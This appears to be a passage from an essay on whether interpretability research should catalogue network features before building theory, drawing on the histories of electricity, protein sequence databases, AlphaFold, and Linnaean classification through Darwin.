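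Shai also suspected that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic really mean that it has no good paradigm. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what term Sharkey would offer instead for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Sharkey had already conceded in the post that interpretability has a paradigm if we regard it as a branch of neuroscience, but could well be pre-paradigmatic as a branch of machine learning. He told Shai he was not sure that the question affects what anyone should do. He thought knowing more neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount. This makes his argument weaker support for letting theory lead, because researchers who neglected a valuable body of theory should have lost more time.

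### The cuckoo's host

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks researchers are describing the wrong thing when they examine only a finished network. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she recalls that Europeans long believed a bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in her nest, and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. Someone who knows how cuckoos evolved can see that the host is being tricked. Saphra argues that researchers who look only at the finished network are liable to tell similar stories about its parts. A part may have lost its original function, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect of training that never had one.

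She gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly only to one class of picture, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons seem necessary. She thinks disabling a neuron after training would not show whether the network needs it, because the damage may come from the neuron's interactions with the rest of the network. She says most of her colleagues ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way.

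Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, provide some evidence that a feature's history matters. They trained sparse autoencoders at seven points in the training of two small language models and tracked which features persisted. In the smaller model they found 51 persistent features, most of them present after the first one per cent of training. Disabling all 51 together raised the model's prediction error by 0.90 nats, from a normal level of about 2.9. Disabling 49 features that were comparably broad at the end of training, but had a less stable history, raised it by 0.57. The margins of error overlap, so the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14, provides better evidence. The usual test, which disables one feature at a time, did not show how much the persistent features mattered.

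These results support Saphra's view that a single snapshot can mislead. They do not show that researchers need a theory first, since Stecher and colleagues made their discovery by cataloguing features at seven points in time instead of one. In 2023, Saphra asked researchers only to repeat their analyses on several copies of a network saved during training. She accepted that some simple claims, such as which neurons respond to a given property, can be supported without studying the network's training history. Her advice is easiest to follow with open models because, as she told Quanta Magazine, companies rarely share intermediate copies of their own.

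The cuckoo example also supports description better than theory. In 1788 the physician Edward Jenner reported that a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the host's own young out of the nest. He had no theory of evolution, but he had watched the nest long enough to cast serious doubt on the idea that the host welcomes the cuckoo. Explaining why the host tolerates it still required evolutionary theory.

In the 2026 position paper, Saphra and her co-authors complain that most mechanistic interpretability remains "fundamentally descriptive", and call for theories that predict what a network will learn before anyone trains it. Biderman and colleagues offer Darwin as a model. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that a moth with a similarly long proboscis lived there. Naturalists found the moth about four decades later.

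This explains well what a theory is for, but not when to look for one. Biderman and colleagues also mention the Wright brothers, who measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and compiled detailed tables of the results. The brothers had enough theory to know that these quantities were worth measuring, but a full account of why wings produce them came only after the brothers had flown.

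## The case that cataloguing and theory advance together

The Wright brothers started measuring before they had a theory of flight and began to theorise while their catalogue of measurements was still incomplete. Some historians of science think research normally proceeds this way, and that it is a mistake to look for a descriptive stage followed by a theoretical one.

The historian John Pickstone gave this view its most general form. His book *Ways of Knowing*, according to the Times Higher Education review *Open your mind to a nutty idea*, identifies three ways of knowing that recur across the centuries: natural history, analysis and experimentalism. Analysis means breaking things down into elements, as chemists do with compounds, and experimentalism means combining elements to produce and control new phenomena. *From Structures and Tensions in Science to Configurational Histories* (Pickstone,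 2016) argues that later forms of knowledge absorb earlier ones without ending them. In the early nineteenth century, for example, comparative anatomists built a new analytical science inside museums that naturalists had founded for their collections, and the naturalists continued their own work. A doctor today may use all three ways of knowing with one patient by classifying a rash, sending blood for chemical analysis and enrolling the patient in a trial.

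Pickstone dated many forms of analysis to around 1800, long after people had begun to sort plants and minerals, so his view is compatible with a weak form of the claim that description came before theory. But if natural history continues after analysis begins, a field does not finish describing before it starts to explain.

### Experiments without a theory to test

Popper thought that experimenters only answer questions that a theorist has already put to them. In *Exploratives Experimentieren*, the historian of physics Steinle notes that Popper gave experiment just two paragraphs in his main book on scientific method, and that philosophers barely challenged his view of it until the 1980s. Steinle studies a kind of research that Popper's view leaves out. *Exploratory Experimentation*, an article on theories of colour, defines this research by the systematic and extensive variation of experimental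 conditions. The experimenter finds out which conditions matter, then looks for a rule that connects them.

Steinle's example is Charles Dufay, who studied electricity in Paris in the 1730s. Dufay rubbed almost every material he could get, and found that all of them except metals and things too soft to rub would then attract light objects. Others had reported that an object's colour affected how strongly a charged body attracted it. Dufay varied the colour and the dye separately, and concluded that only the dye mattered.

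Dufay also investigated a rebound that most earlier writers had left out of their histories. A scrap of gold leaf would fly to a rubbed glass tube, touch it and spring away, and the tube would then keep it floating in the air. Dufay inferred that the leaf had picked up electricity from the glass and that electrified bodies repel each other. He then brought up a rubbed piece of copal, a hard resin, which should have repelled the leaf too, but the leaf flew towards it. After trying many more materials, he sorted them into those that behaved like glass and those that behaved like copal. He concluded that bodies with the same kind of electricity repel each other and bodies with different kinds attract.

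Dufay produced most of his facts by deliberately changing the conditions, so he was not cataloguing in the naturalist's sense. He was not testing a developed theory either, because he had no account of what electricity was. But he did have expectations, and the copal surprised him only because it broke a rule he had just formed. His work therefore does not revive Lorenz's idea of observation without preconceptions. It does weaken Kuhn's suggestion that investigators without a paradigm collect facts almost at random, because Dufay had no more of a paradigm than his predecessors, yet he varied conditions methodically and was led to a distinction that nobody had thought of.

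Exploration of this kind may still allow very different theories. In his book on the beginnings of electromagnetism, Steinle credits exploratory work with producing decisive new concepts. Yet André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday explored the same newly discovered effects and arrived at incompatible theories.

### Collecting inside the laboratory

If Pickstone is right, collecting should also have continued in sciences whose practitioners claimed to have abandoned it. Strasser argues that it did. He distinguishes two ways of reaching general conclusions about living things. Experimenters usually study one convenient species and assume that others work similarly. In 1961, for example, the molecular biologists Jacques Monod and François Jacob declared that what is true of the bacterium *E. coli* must also be true of elephants. Strasser notes that they did not test this on elephants. Naturalists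 instead bring many species together in one place, put them in a common format and compare them.

Some people combined collecting with experiment. *Laboratories, Museums, and the Comparative Perspective* (Strasser, 2010) describes how the bacteriologist George Nuttall tried to measure the relationships between species from their blood. For example, he injected a rabbit with dog serum, and the rabbit produced antibodies against it. The rabbit's serum then reacted strongly with dog serum, less strongly with cat serum and not at all with crab serum. By 1904 he had carried out 16,000 tests on 586 species, using blood that naturalists, zoos and colonial institutions had sent him from around the world. He collected as widely as any museum curator, and each entry in his collection was an experimental result.

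Biochemists who studied proteins in the 1950s and 1960s worked in a similar way. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds, and its sequence is their order. Frederick Sanger completed the first protein sequence, that of ox insulin, by 1953. He also sequenced insulin from pigs, sheep, horses and whales. Natural selection tends to eliminate changes in the parts of a protein that matter most, so the parts that are identical across species are probably the important ones. In Stockholm, Margareta and Birger Blombäck applied this reasoning to a protein fragment involved in blood clotting. To get enough species, they and a visiting American biochemist flew to the annual reindeer hunt in Lapland, where a herder lassoed animals so they could draw blood.

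Sanger's team found that insulin differed between species in a part that they had thought important for its function. This puzzled them, but they asked for more comparisons. Their reasoning depended on evolutionary theory, which they were using to interpret a collection they were still making.

### Dayhoff's Atlas

The best evidence for this view is the *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure*, a book first published in 1965. *Collecting, Comparing, and Computing Sequences* (Strasser, 2010) traces the *Atlas* to several largely unrelated lines of research. Biochemists had compared proteins to find out how they worked. Other researchers had collected sequences in the hope of cracking the genetic code by spotting patterns in them. Meanwhile Robert Ledley, a dentist who had also trained in physics, was looking for ways to use computers in biology and medicine.

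Ledley hired Margaret Dayhoff, a quantum chemist who had used punched-card machines for her doctoral calculations. By the early 1960s they had written programs that could reassemble a protein's sequence from overlapping fragments in less than five minutes. Richard Eck, a biologist at the National Cancer Institute, had independently developed a similar method. He had also compiled 61 protein sequences, aligned with related ones, to support his own solution to the genetic code. Eck wrongly thought that neighbouring code words overlapped, but his experience of collecting sequences was still useful.

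Dayhoff and Eck produced the first edition of the *Atlas* with Marie Chang, a mathematician, and Minnie Sochard, a microbiologist. It had just under 100 pages and contained 65 proteins according to Georgia Tech's lecture slides *Margaret Dayhoff*, or around 70 according to Strasser. Each entry gave a protein's sequence, its source and any remarks on how researchers had obtained it. Related sequences from different species appeared one above another, so readers could quickly see which parts had stayed the same. Strasser regards the *Atlas* as the first such collection not tied to a particular research question.

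The makers of the *Atlas*, Dayhoff and Eck, soon used it to improve a method of dating when species diverged. In 1962 Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling had proposed that the differences between two species' proteins accumulate at a constant rate, so the number of differences could be used to measure how long ago the species split. But counting differences gives too low a number, because two changes to an amino acid at the same position leave at most one visible difference. Dayhoff and Eck used all the data in the *Atlas* to estimate how often each amino acid replaces each of the others, and used these frequencies to correct the count. For two versions of cytochrome c, a protein that cells use to release energy, they estimated that 52 visible differences had resulted from as many as 92 changes.

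Dayhoff refined the method over the following years. Let M be a table of the probabilities that each amino acid will have turned into each other one after a stretch of evolution short enough that one position in a hundred changes. Multiplying M by itself gives the probabilities after two such stretches, and Mⁿ gives them after n. The calculation assumes that the next change at a position depends only on the amino acid there now, and that replacements were about as likely in the past as in the data. The method therefore required a model of evolution as well as the numbers from the catalogue.

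In the 1966 edition, Dayhoff and Eck used cytochrome c to draw a family tree of species including yeast, tuna, kangaroos and humans. Its branching matched that of the tree Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash published a year later, which people often mistake for the first tree made from protein sequences with a computer. Also in 1966, Eck and Dayhoff found that one half of ferredoxin, a protein that helps plants capture energy from light, resembled the other. They inferred that it had evolved when a shorter protein doubled. Dayhoff noted that the biochemists who published the sequence had missed this.

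The *Atlas* clearly supports the claim that cataloguing enabled theory in molecular evolution, because Dayhoff and Eck could not have estimated replacement frequencies from one or two proteins. It does not support the advice to catalogue first and theorise later. Zuckerkandl and Pauling proposed their central idea three years before the *Atlas* appeared, when they had some sequences but not a large collection.

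Theory also shaped the catalogue. From 1974 Dayhoff organised the *Atlas* by superfamilies, groups of proteins that she judged to share an ancestor. By 1976 she had 116 and guessed that these were about a tenth of the total. Later programs for searching sequence databases used her replacement table to recognise distantly related proteins. A 1983 search, included in the Georgia Tech slides, matched a cancer-causing gene in a monkey virus with a human protein that makes cells grow. The match suggested how the virus causes cancer, a question nobody had in mind when assembling the sequences.

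Many of Dayhoff's colleagues did not think she was doing science. When she wanted to join a professional society, the biochemist John Edsall told her that compiling the *Atlas* hardly counted as research of her own. In 1981, after the US National Institutes of Health turned down a funding request, she complained that "databases do not inspire excitement". Even if cataloguing and theory advance together, scientists may not reward them equally.

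### From the Protein Data Bank to AlphaFold

A protein works because its chain folds into a particular shape, which a person cannot tell by reading the sequence. Crystallographers traditionally grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays through it and work out the shape from the resulting pattern. This can take years. In the early 1970s Helen Berman, Edgar Meyer and Walter Hamilton set up the Protein Data Bank at Brookhaven National Laboratory to collect the results. Its founding is usually dated to 1971, when seven structures were available, though Strasser gives 1973.

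Crystallographers were reluctant to deposit their data. In 1987 one of them complained that for certain kinds of molecule, the data behind three-quarters of published structures were unavailable. By the end of the decade, after years of negotiation, campaigners had persuaded journals to publish a structure only if its discoverers had deposited the data. The collection passed 100,000 structures in 2014 and 200,000 in 2023.

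DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of these structures. In 2020 it entered the program in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Judges score each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly according to how much of the chain lies close to its true position, and they regard about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. Its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best team's was 2.8. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

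As of 2026, biologists routinely predict the shape of an ordinary single protein before trying to determine it by experiment. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In one standard test, it placed about 76 per cent of small molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position. Assessors in the 2024 round of CASP found that RNA structures and the binding of antibodies to their targets were still considerably harder to predict than single proteins.

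Part of the theory behind AlphaFold is older than the catalogue. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen unfolded a protein called ribonuclease in a test tube and found that it could fold itself up again. He concluded that a protein's sequence normally determines its shape, which is the reason to expect that the shape can be predicted from the sequence. AlphaFold's designers also knew that two amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together over the course of evolution. The program therefore begins by aligning a protein's sequence with related sequences, much as Dayhoff had done in print. Its accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences.

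But AlphaFold 2 did not provide new general claims about why proteins fold as they do. It predicts the final shape without describing how the chain gets there, and it is unreliable about whether a small mutation will stop a protein from folding. Theory, as defined here, must explain as well as predict, so the Data Bank produced predictions but not a theory.

In 2022, however, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov reported evidence that AlphaFold had learned an approximation of the physical energy that determines which protein shapes are most stable. If so, the network contains something like a general principle of folding, in a form that nobody can yet read. Until interpretability researchers extract that principle, biologists have an extremely useful tool but much the same theory of folding as before.

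If the Data Bank were judged only by whether it explained folding, it would give little support to the view that cataloguing leads to theory. Yet few would now say that the crystallographers wasted their time. A catalogue of a network's features could similarly help someone predict when a model will misbehave without explaining why it learned those features.

### Physics and biology of the same network

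In interpretability, Simon and colleagues make the most explicit case for advancing cataloguing and theory together. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, meaning that the two fields study the same networks at different levels. A mathematical theory of training can make precise predictions about averages, but it is too low-level to explain what a feature means. Even a function that tells dogs from cats using pixels is too complicated to write down, which, they remark, is why people invented deep learning. Interpretability researchers can describe what parts of a network do, but they rely heavily on human judgement.

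Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to help in two ways. One is to state precisely, and where necessary challenge, four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make:

- Features correspond to directions in a network's activations.
- Features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network.
- Each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Networks build complicated computations out of simpler, separable ones.

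A theory might derive each assumption from the data and the training process and show when it holds. This would help determine which directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary reflect the network and which are artifacts of the method. A theory could also help by explaining how and why a mechanism forms during training, the question that Saphra thinks most of her colleagues neglect.

In return, interpretability researchers give theorists phenomena to explain. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with p hours, where the count returns to zero after p − 1. They found that the network turned each number a into an angle, 2πka/p, for each of a few whole numbers k. It then combined the angles x and y of the two numbers using the trigonometric rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This works because adding angles moves a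 point round a circle, just as adding hours moves a hand round a clock. Nobody had programmed this method into the network. Simon and colleagues list it among the findings that have prompted mathematical work on learning, along with induction heads, which are parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and help the model repeat what came after it.

Theorists have already used discoveries from interpretability, but much of what Simon and colleagues offer in return is still a hope. For example, they expect theorists to take up to a decade to define a feature. Many interpretability researchers will have to decide what to catalogue well before then.

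The comparison with physics and biology is also less straightforward than it looks, because it gives learning mechanics two different roles. Simon and colleagues add psychology as a third level, which covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals, and put interpretability in the middle. Learning mechanics is then a neighbouring science that supplies interpretability with methods and results. But they also hope that it can do for interpretability what evolution did for biology, and make sense of a network's parts by explaining where they came from. Physicists gave biologists X-ray crystallography, but explaining why there are so many species of beetle took evolutionary theory, which Darwin built largely out of biological evidence. Learning mechanics theorists could make a good deal of progress without interpretability researchers if their field is to be like physics, but they will need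 to work closely with what those researchers find if it is to be like evolutionary theory.

### Is "both at once" advice?

The main weakness of the proposal that researchers should describe and theorise at the same time is that it is hard to disagree with. Nearly every field has some people who do each. A laboratory that spends 95 per cent of its budget on cataloguing features and one that spends 95 per cent on mathematics could both claim to follow the proposal. This is hardly the fault of Pickstone and Strasser, who set out to describe how science has worked, not to advise on funding it, but it means that anyone who wants guidance from their histories has to add something.

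A specific version of this case could start with what cataloguers and theorists should do for each other. Cataloguers would name at least one theoretical question that a new kind of entry could help answer. They would also record how they obtained each entry, as Dayhoff did, so that people with other questions could use it later. Theorists would make predictions about things nobody has catalogued yet, such as which features will appear first in training or which will lie close together, and cataloguers would check them.

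It would also have to include a rule for when to move money between cataloguing and theory. If theorists keep making predictions that nobody can test because the descriptions are too poor, the field needs better descriptions. If the catalogue grows for several years and nobody uses it to answer a question, the next grant should probably go to theorists, or to people who want to change what the catalogue contains.

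Setting the deadline would be difficult. Dayhoff and Eck got results from the *Atlas* within about a year, but AlphaFold's success in 2020 came nearly fifty years after the Protein Data Bank was founded. A strict reviewer who asked in 1985 whether the Data Bank was about to solve the folding problem would have closed it. But crystallographers were already using it to work out new structures by comparison with old ones, which would have been reason enough to keep it open if the test was whether it was useful for anything. That is the better test for a catalogue of features, provided that its compilers are not the only ones judging.

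## Did evolutionary theory need Linnaean classification?

People who say that description came first in biology usually have Carl Linnaeus and Charles Darwin in mind. Linnaeus, a Swedish botanist, published the first edition of his classification, *Systema Naturae*, in 1735. Naturalists waited another 124 years for a theory that explained their collections, which Darwin published in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

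Darwin argued that living species descend, with changes, from a small number of common ancestors, and that natural selection was the main cause of those changes. Many of his readers accepted common descent but rejected natural selection. Classification may have helped him much more with common descent than with natural selection.

### Ranks, names and flowers

Linnaeus sorted species into genera, genera into orders, and orders into classes, so every plant or animal belonged to groups nested within larger groups. He also gave species shorter names. Botanists used to identify a species by a descriptive Latin phrase, such as one meaning "plantain with downy, oval to lance-shaped leaves, a cylindrical spike and a rounded stalk". Linnaeus called this plant *Plantago media*. He did not fully work out his two-part names until the 1750s. Because they described very little, botanists could learn more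 about a plant without having to rename it.

Linnaeus sorted plants into classes mostly by the number and arrangement of their stamens, the male parts of the flower, and into orders mostly by the number of female parts. A beginner could do this with a flower and a lens, but the method separated plants that resemble each other in almost everything else. Sage has two stamens and most other members of the mint family have four, so Linnaeus put sage in a class with lilac and put mint and thyme in another. He knew that this sexual system was artificial. He published fragments of a natural classification and called the natural method the ultimate aim of botany.

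Linnaeus tried other people's systems before settling on his own. *Natural history and information overload*, a study of his working papers, describes a manuscript of 1729 in which he listed the plants of three Swedish regions, using a different predecessor's system for each. In the next two years he catalogued the plants in gardens around Uppsala. He arranged the first two versions of this catalogue by the system of the French botanist Joseph Pitton de Tournefort, and a few weeks later rearranged the plants by their sexual parts. He could change the arrangement without collecting or describing the plants again.

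French naturalists tried to improve on Linnaeus by using many characters at once. Michel Adanson and Antoine-Laurent de Jussieu grouped plants by their overall affinity, and Georges Cuvier did something similar for animals by dissecting them. Such a natural classification helps people guess facts that nobody has recorded. In *Introductory Lecture to a Course of Lectures on Materia Medica*, a nineteenth-century American lecturer on drugs preferred Jussieu's method because it grouped plants with similar products, which is useful to a physician looking for a substitute.

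Others kept the sexual system for its convenience. In January 1831 a critic writing in *Book Reviews* attacked the botanist John Lindley for trying to make it obsolete. The critic admired the natural method as the basis for a history of plants, but thought it a very poor guide for identifying them. By the time Darwin left England that December, botanists therefore had one arrangement for identifying plants and another for showing how they were related, though they did not agree on what "related" meant.

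### Were the cataloguers essentialists?

According to many textbooks, Darwin had to overthrow the assumptions behind Linnaean classification. Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist of the twentieth century, argued that earlier taxonomists were essentialists, who believed that each species had a fixed essence shared by all its members and that differences between individuals were unimportant imperfections. If Mayr was right, these taxonomists held a theory incompatible with evolution, and their catalogue hindered Darwin as much as it helped him.

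The historian Mary Winsor rejects this account. Yamamoto (2012) summarises her argument in *Winsor's Challenge to the "Essentialism Story" in Biology* and then defends Mayr. Winsor says that working naturalists grouped organisms by clusters of characters, none of which every member had to have. For example, suppose one plant has hairy leaves and blue flowers, a second has hairy leaves and a square stem, and a third has blue flowers and a square stem. A naturalist could put them in one genus because each has two of the three characters, even though no character is shared by all three plants. Linnaeus and Cuvier also built groups around a typical example and added whatever resembled it in most respects. Winsor argues that when Linnaeus called a character "essential", he meant only that it was a handy way to tell one genus from another. The historian Staffan Müller-Wille also denies that taxonomists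 relied on rigid definitions.

Winsor attributes Mayr's version of the story to his career. Mayr had trained as a museum taxonomist in Berlin, and when he moved to New York in the 1930s he found that leading biologists considered work on collections little better than stamp collecting. By presenting Darwin as the founder of a new way of thinking about species, he could give taxonomists a central place in modern biology. This possible motive is a reason to check Mayr's history, but it does not refute it.

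Yamamoto replies that a taxonomist could group organisms flexibly and still be an essentialist about why they vary. He follows the philosopher Elliott Sober, who attributes to Aristotle and many later naturalists the belief that each kind of organism has a natural state and that interfering forces cause deviations from it. A naturalist who held this belief could accept any amount of variation. In Sober's view, Francis Galton and others were later the first to treat variation as having laws of its own.

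Winsor and Yamamoto may both be largely right, because Winsor mainly describes how naturalists sorted specimens, while Yamamoto asks how they explained the differences. Winsor's evidence is better for genera and larger groups than for species. Even so, if naturalists could sort specimens without relying on essences, someone with very different beliefs could use the results. Linnaeus himself changed his mind about creation after he came to think a new species had arisen by hybridisation, and he did not have to start his catalogue again.

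Some naturalists before Darwin had theories about the patterns they catalogued. Cuvier thought certain characters go together because the parts of an animal must suit one another for it to live. An animal with a gut for digesting meat, for example, also needs teeth and claws for catching it. Some British naturalists in the 1820s and 1830s expected to find animals arranged in circles of five, and looked for groups to fill the gaps. These examples count against the philosopher John Wilkins's blog post *The strange inversion of natural classification* (Evolving Thoughts, 2010), which says of pre-Darwinian classification that "There simply was no theory". His claim that the classifications did not depend on common descent is better supported. Darwin could therefore use them as evidence for common descent without arguing in a circle.

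### What Darwin learned after the voyage

Sulloway (1982), in *Darwin's Conversion*, shows that Darwin did not realise that species evolve when he visited the Galápagos Islands in 1835. The legend that he did, after noticing that each island had finches with a different beak, gives description too little credit. Of the thirteen species of Galápagos finch that ornithologists later recognised, Darwin identified only six as finches. He took the cactus finch for a relative of orioles and blackbirds, and the warbler finch for a wren. He also failed to label most of his specimens by island, and later had to reconstruct the localities from his shipmates' collections.

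Darwin did better with the mockingbirds. He noticed that birds from different islands differed slightly, and wrote that if such observations had any foundation, they "would undermine the stability of Species". For a long time nobody knew when he had written this, until Sulloway dated the notes by their spelling. They contain "occassion", "Pacifick" and "coral", which Darwin had previously spelled "corall". He used these three spellings together only between late November 1835 and mid-September 1836. Comparison with his other specimen lists narrows the date to the middle of 1836, when he was on his way home.

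Sulloway thinks Darwin was still only in doubt, since in the same passage he suspected that the birds were mere varieties. Hodge (2010) thinks Darwin already favoured the transmutation of species, then the usual term for evolution, and conjectures that the distribution of birds on the South American mainland had persuaded him. Either way, Darwin could not tell how unusual his Galápagos specimens were. He had not visited the coast north of Lima, so for all he knew the islands' birds also lived in Ecuador.

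Darwin needed people with large collections to classify his birds. The ornithologist John Gould examined them at the Zoological Society of London in January 1837. *Remarks on a Group of Ground Finches from Mr. Darwin's Collection* (Gould 1837) describes the finches as "an entirely new group" that seemed to live only in the Galápagos. The printed report mentions 14 species but names 13. Gould found the finches much alike, differing mainly in the form of the bill. He also decided that the mockingbirds belonged to three separate species. According to Hodge, Darwin had accepted that judgement by early March.

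Gould, who was not looking for evidence of evolution, could call the finches new because ornithologists had already named thousands of birds and kept specimens for comparison, and none matched. His work gave Darwin a problem that he could not have stated on the islands. The Galápagos birds were mostly distinct species found nowhere else, yet they resembled the birds of America rather than those of similar volcanic islands elsewhere. This was hard to explain if a creator had made them to suit their surroundings.

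Darwin's fossils also needed a specialist to classify them. During the voyage he thought one came from a relative of the rhinoceros, but the anatomist Richard Owen found that it was closer to anteaters and armadillos, which still live in South America. Owen identified another as a gigantic llama, and Darwin took it as evidence that the continent's extinct animals resembled its living ones. Owen also saw in it features of both ruminants, such as camels, and pachyderms, a group that then included tapirs. Cuvier had ranked these as the two most distinct orders of mammals. The llama identification was wrong, because in 2015 researchers compared ancient proteins and placed the animal, now called *Macrauchenia*, closer to horses and rhinoceroses than to llamas. Darwin's generalisation still held because it rested on many other animals.

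### The notebooks and the barnacles

Darwin recorded in his private *Journal* that he opened his first notebook on the transmutation of species in July 1837. He wrote that the South American fossils and the Galápagos species had greatly struck him since about March, and that these facts, especially the latter, were the origin of all his views.

In his autobiography, written in 1876, Darwin said that he had worked "on true Baconian principles" and collected facts on a wholesale scale without any theory. But a page from his 1837 notebook, reproduced in *The Life and Letters of Charles Darwin*, begins a sentence with "My theory" and lists the subjects it would lead people to study, including fossils, instincts, heredity and hybrids. Brady compares the autobiography with the letter to Fawcett about the gravel pit, and quotes advice that Darwin gave a young scientist in 1863. Darwin told him to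 let theory guide his observations but to publish very little of it until he had made his reputation, because theory makes people doubt the observations.

The autobiography is misleading but not entirely false. In July 1837 Darwin had a theory that species change and share ancestors, but not yet natural selection. He found it after 28 September 1838, when he read the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations can grow much faster than their food supply. Darwin saw that most offspring must therefore die, and that those with useful differences would survive more often. His *Journal* does not mention Malthus. In its entry for 14 September, he complained that he had "frittered" away the preceding days on transmutation theories and on correcting a geological paper.

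Darwin wrote a 35-page sketch of the theory in 1842 and expanded it to about 230 pages in 1844. Much of his famous descriptive work came later. In 1845 the botanist Joseph Hooker reported on several hundred plant species that Darwin had collected in the Galápagos, and showed that different islands often had different, closely related species. Darwin was delighted, because he had always been nervous about making this claim for the animals. Hooker's plants gave him the rigorous example that his badly labelled finches could not, and he never mentioned the finches in the *Origin*.

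On 1 October 1846 Darwin began to study a barnacle, and for most of the next eight years he dissected, described and classified barnacles from all over the world. Hooker had remarked that hardly anyone had a right to examine the question of species without having described many, and Darwin found this painfully true. His *Journal* records 36 days on one genus and 19 on another. On 9 September 1854 he finished packing up the specimens and began sorting his notes for the species theory.

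Darwin had written out his theory two years before he started studying barnacles, so it cannot have come from that work. At least once, the theory helped him understand the barnacles. Most barnacles are hermaphrodites, but in a few species Darwin found tiny males attached to the larger animals, and at first he took some of them for parasites. He told Hooker he would never have made sense of them if his theory had not convinced him that a hermaphrodite species must change into one with separate sexes by very small steps. A hermaphrodite barnacle with a few extra males attached was one of these steps.

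Darwin's work on barnacles helped his argument. He found variation in almost every part he examined closely, and he told Hooker that this was odious to him as a classifier but pleasant as a theorist. He later said that the work had been of considerable use when he discussed classification in the *Origin*, but he doubted whether it had been worth so much time. He published the *Origin* on 24 November 1859, five years after packing up the barnacles.

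### Groups within groups

Darwin used the work of earlier classifiers most directly in a chapter towards the end of the *Origin*. He called the arrangement of living things in groups within groups a "grand fact", and said that common descent explained it. The classifiers had intended only to arrange their specimens in a sensible order. To see how they could have recorded evidence of ancestry without knowing it, take four animals and six characters:

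| Character | Mouse | Bat | Bird | Lizard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fur | yes | yes | no | no |
| Feeds its young on milk | yes | yes | no | no |
| Excretes waste nitrogen mainly as uric acid | no | no | yes | yes |
| Wings | no | yes | yes | no |
| Generates most of its own body heat | yes | yes | yes | no |

The animals with a "yes" for a character form a group. Two groups nest if one lies entirely inside the other or if they have no members in common. The mouse and the bat form the group for both fur and milk, and the bird and the lizard form the group for uric acid. These two groups share no members, and both lie inside the group with backbones, so all the groups nest.

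Two groups conflict if they overlap and neither contains the other. The bat has both wings and fur, but the bird has only wings and the mouse has only fur, so a classifier can't use both characters to define groups in one set of ranks. Body heat conflicts with uric acid in the same way. Wings and body heat don't conflict, because the bat and the bird are both inside the group that generates heat. Someone who recorded only wings and body heat would have no reason to doubt the resulting arrangement, so a classifier needs many characters to find out which ones mislead.

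Common descent explains why most characters should nest. If fur evolved once, in an ancestor of the mouse and the bat, and all of that ancestor's descendants kept it, then the animals with fur form a complete branch of the family tree. Two branches of a tree are either separate or one lies inside the other, because branches never grow back together. Characters that evolve once and persist must therefore nest. Characters can conflict only if one evolves more than once, as wings did, or if some descendants lose it, as snakes lost their legs.

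More detailed description often resolves a conflict. A bat's wing and a bird's wing are similar in use but built differently. The bat's is a membrane stretched over four long fingers, and the bird's is a feathered arm with only a few reduced fingers. Cuvier could explain why flying animals need wings by the requirements of flight. Darwin could explain that too, and also why a bat's wing contains the same arrangement of bones as a mole's paw and a porpoise's flipper, which Cuvier's principle did not explain.

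Nesting would be surprising if characters were independent. Suppose each character occurs in exactly two of the four animals, and chance decides which two. Only two of the six possible pairs nest with fur (the mouse and the bat again, or the bird and the lizard), so the probability that a second character nests with fur is 1/3. The probability that ten more characters would all nest with fur is (1/3)¹⁰, about one in 59,000. Real characters are not independent, since an animal that makes its own heat has more use for fur, so this calculation exaggerates the strength of the evidence. But many characters have no obvious connection, such as fur and the three small bones that mammals have in each ear.

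One objection is that naturalists may have found nested groups only because they had decided in advance to make them. Linnaeus would have put almost anything into groups within groups, and he used the same ranks for minerals, which do not have ancestors. Brady reports a related argument from the taxonomists Kevin de Queiroz and Michael Donoghue, who say that since people can arrange the same data in other ways, they need the theory of descent to justify choosing a hierarchy.

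The objection is correct about the ranks, since a librarian can shelve books in groups within groups without supposing that they are related. But characters that played no part in making the groups often agree with them, and that agreement needs explaining. Linnaeus separated sage from mint because of its stamens, and his precise record let botanists see that the stems, leaves and flowers did not fit this separation. The natural classifiers used many characters at once, and further characters usually confirmed their larger groups. Linnaeus gave Darwin the form of the grand fact, groups within groups, but Jussieu's and Cuvier's methods did more to show that this pattern exists in nature.

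### A test that used no anatomy

Darwin's successors could repeat the comparison with characters that no early naturalist had seen. In 1982 the biologist David Penny, with Leslie Foulds and Michael Hendy, published a test of common descent in response to Karl Popper's remark that Darwinism was not a testable scientific theory. They took five proteins from the same 11 species and built a separate family tree from each protein. The five trees should be similar if the species share a history, but there is no obvious reason to expect this if each species had a separate origin.

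Agreement by chance is very unlikely because there are so many possible trees. Some trees show how species are connected without showing where the oldest ancestor lies. For three species there is only one such tree, and it has three branches. A fourth species can join any of these branches, which gives three possible trees, each with five branches. A fifth species can join any of five branches, a sixth any of seven, and so on, until the eleventh can join any of 17. The number of trees for 11 species is therefore 3 × 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 13 × 15 × 17 = 34,459,425.

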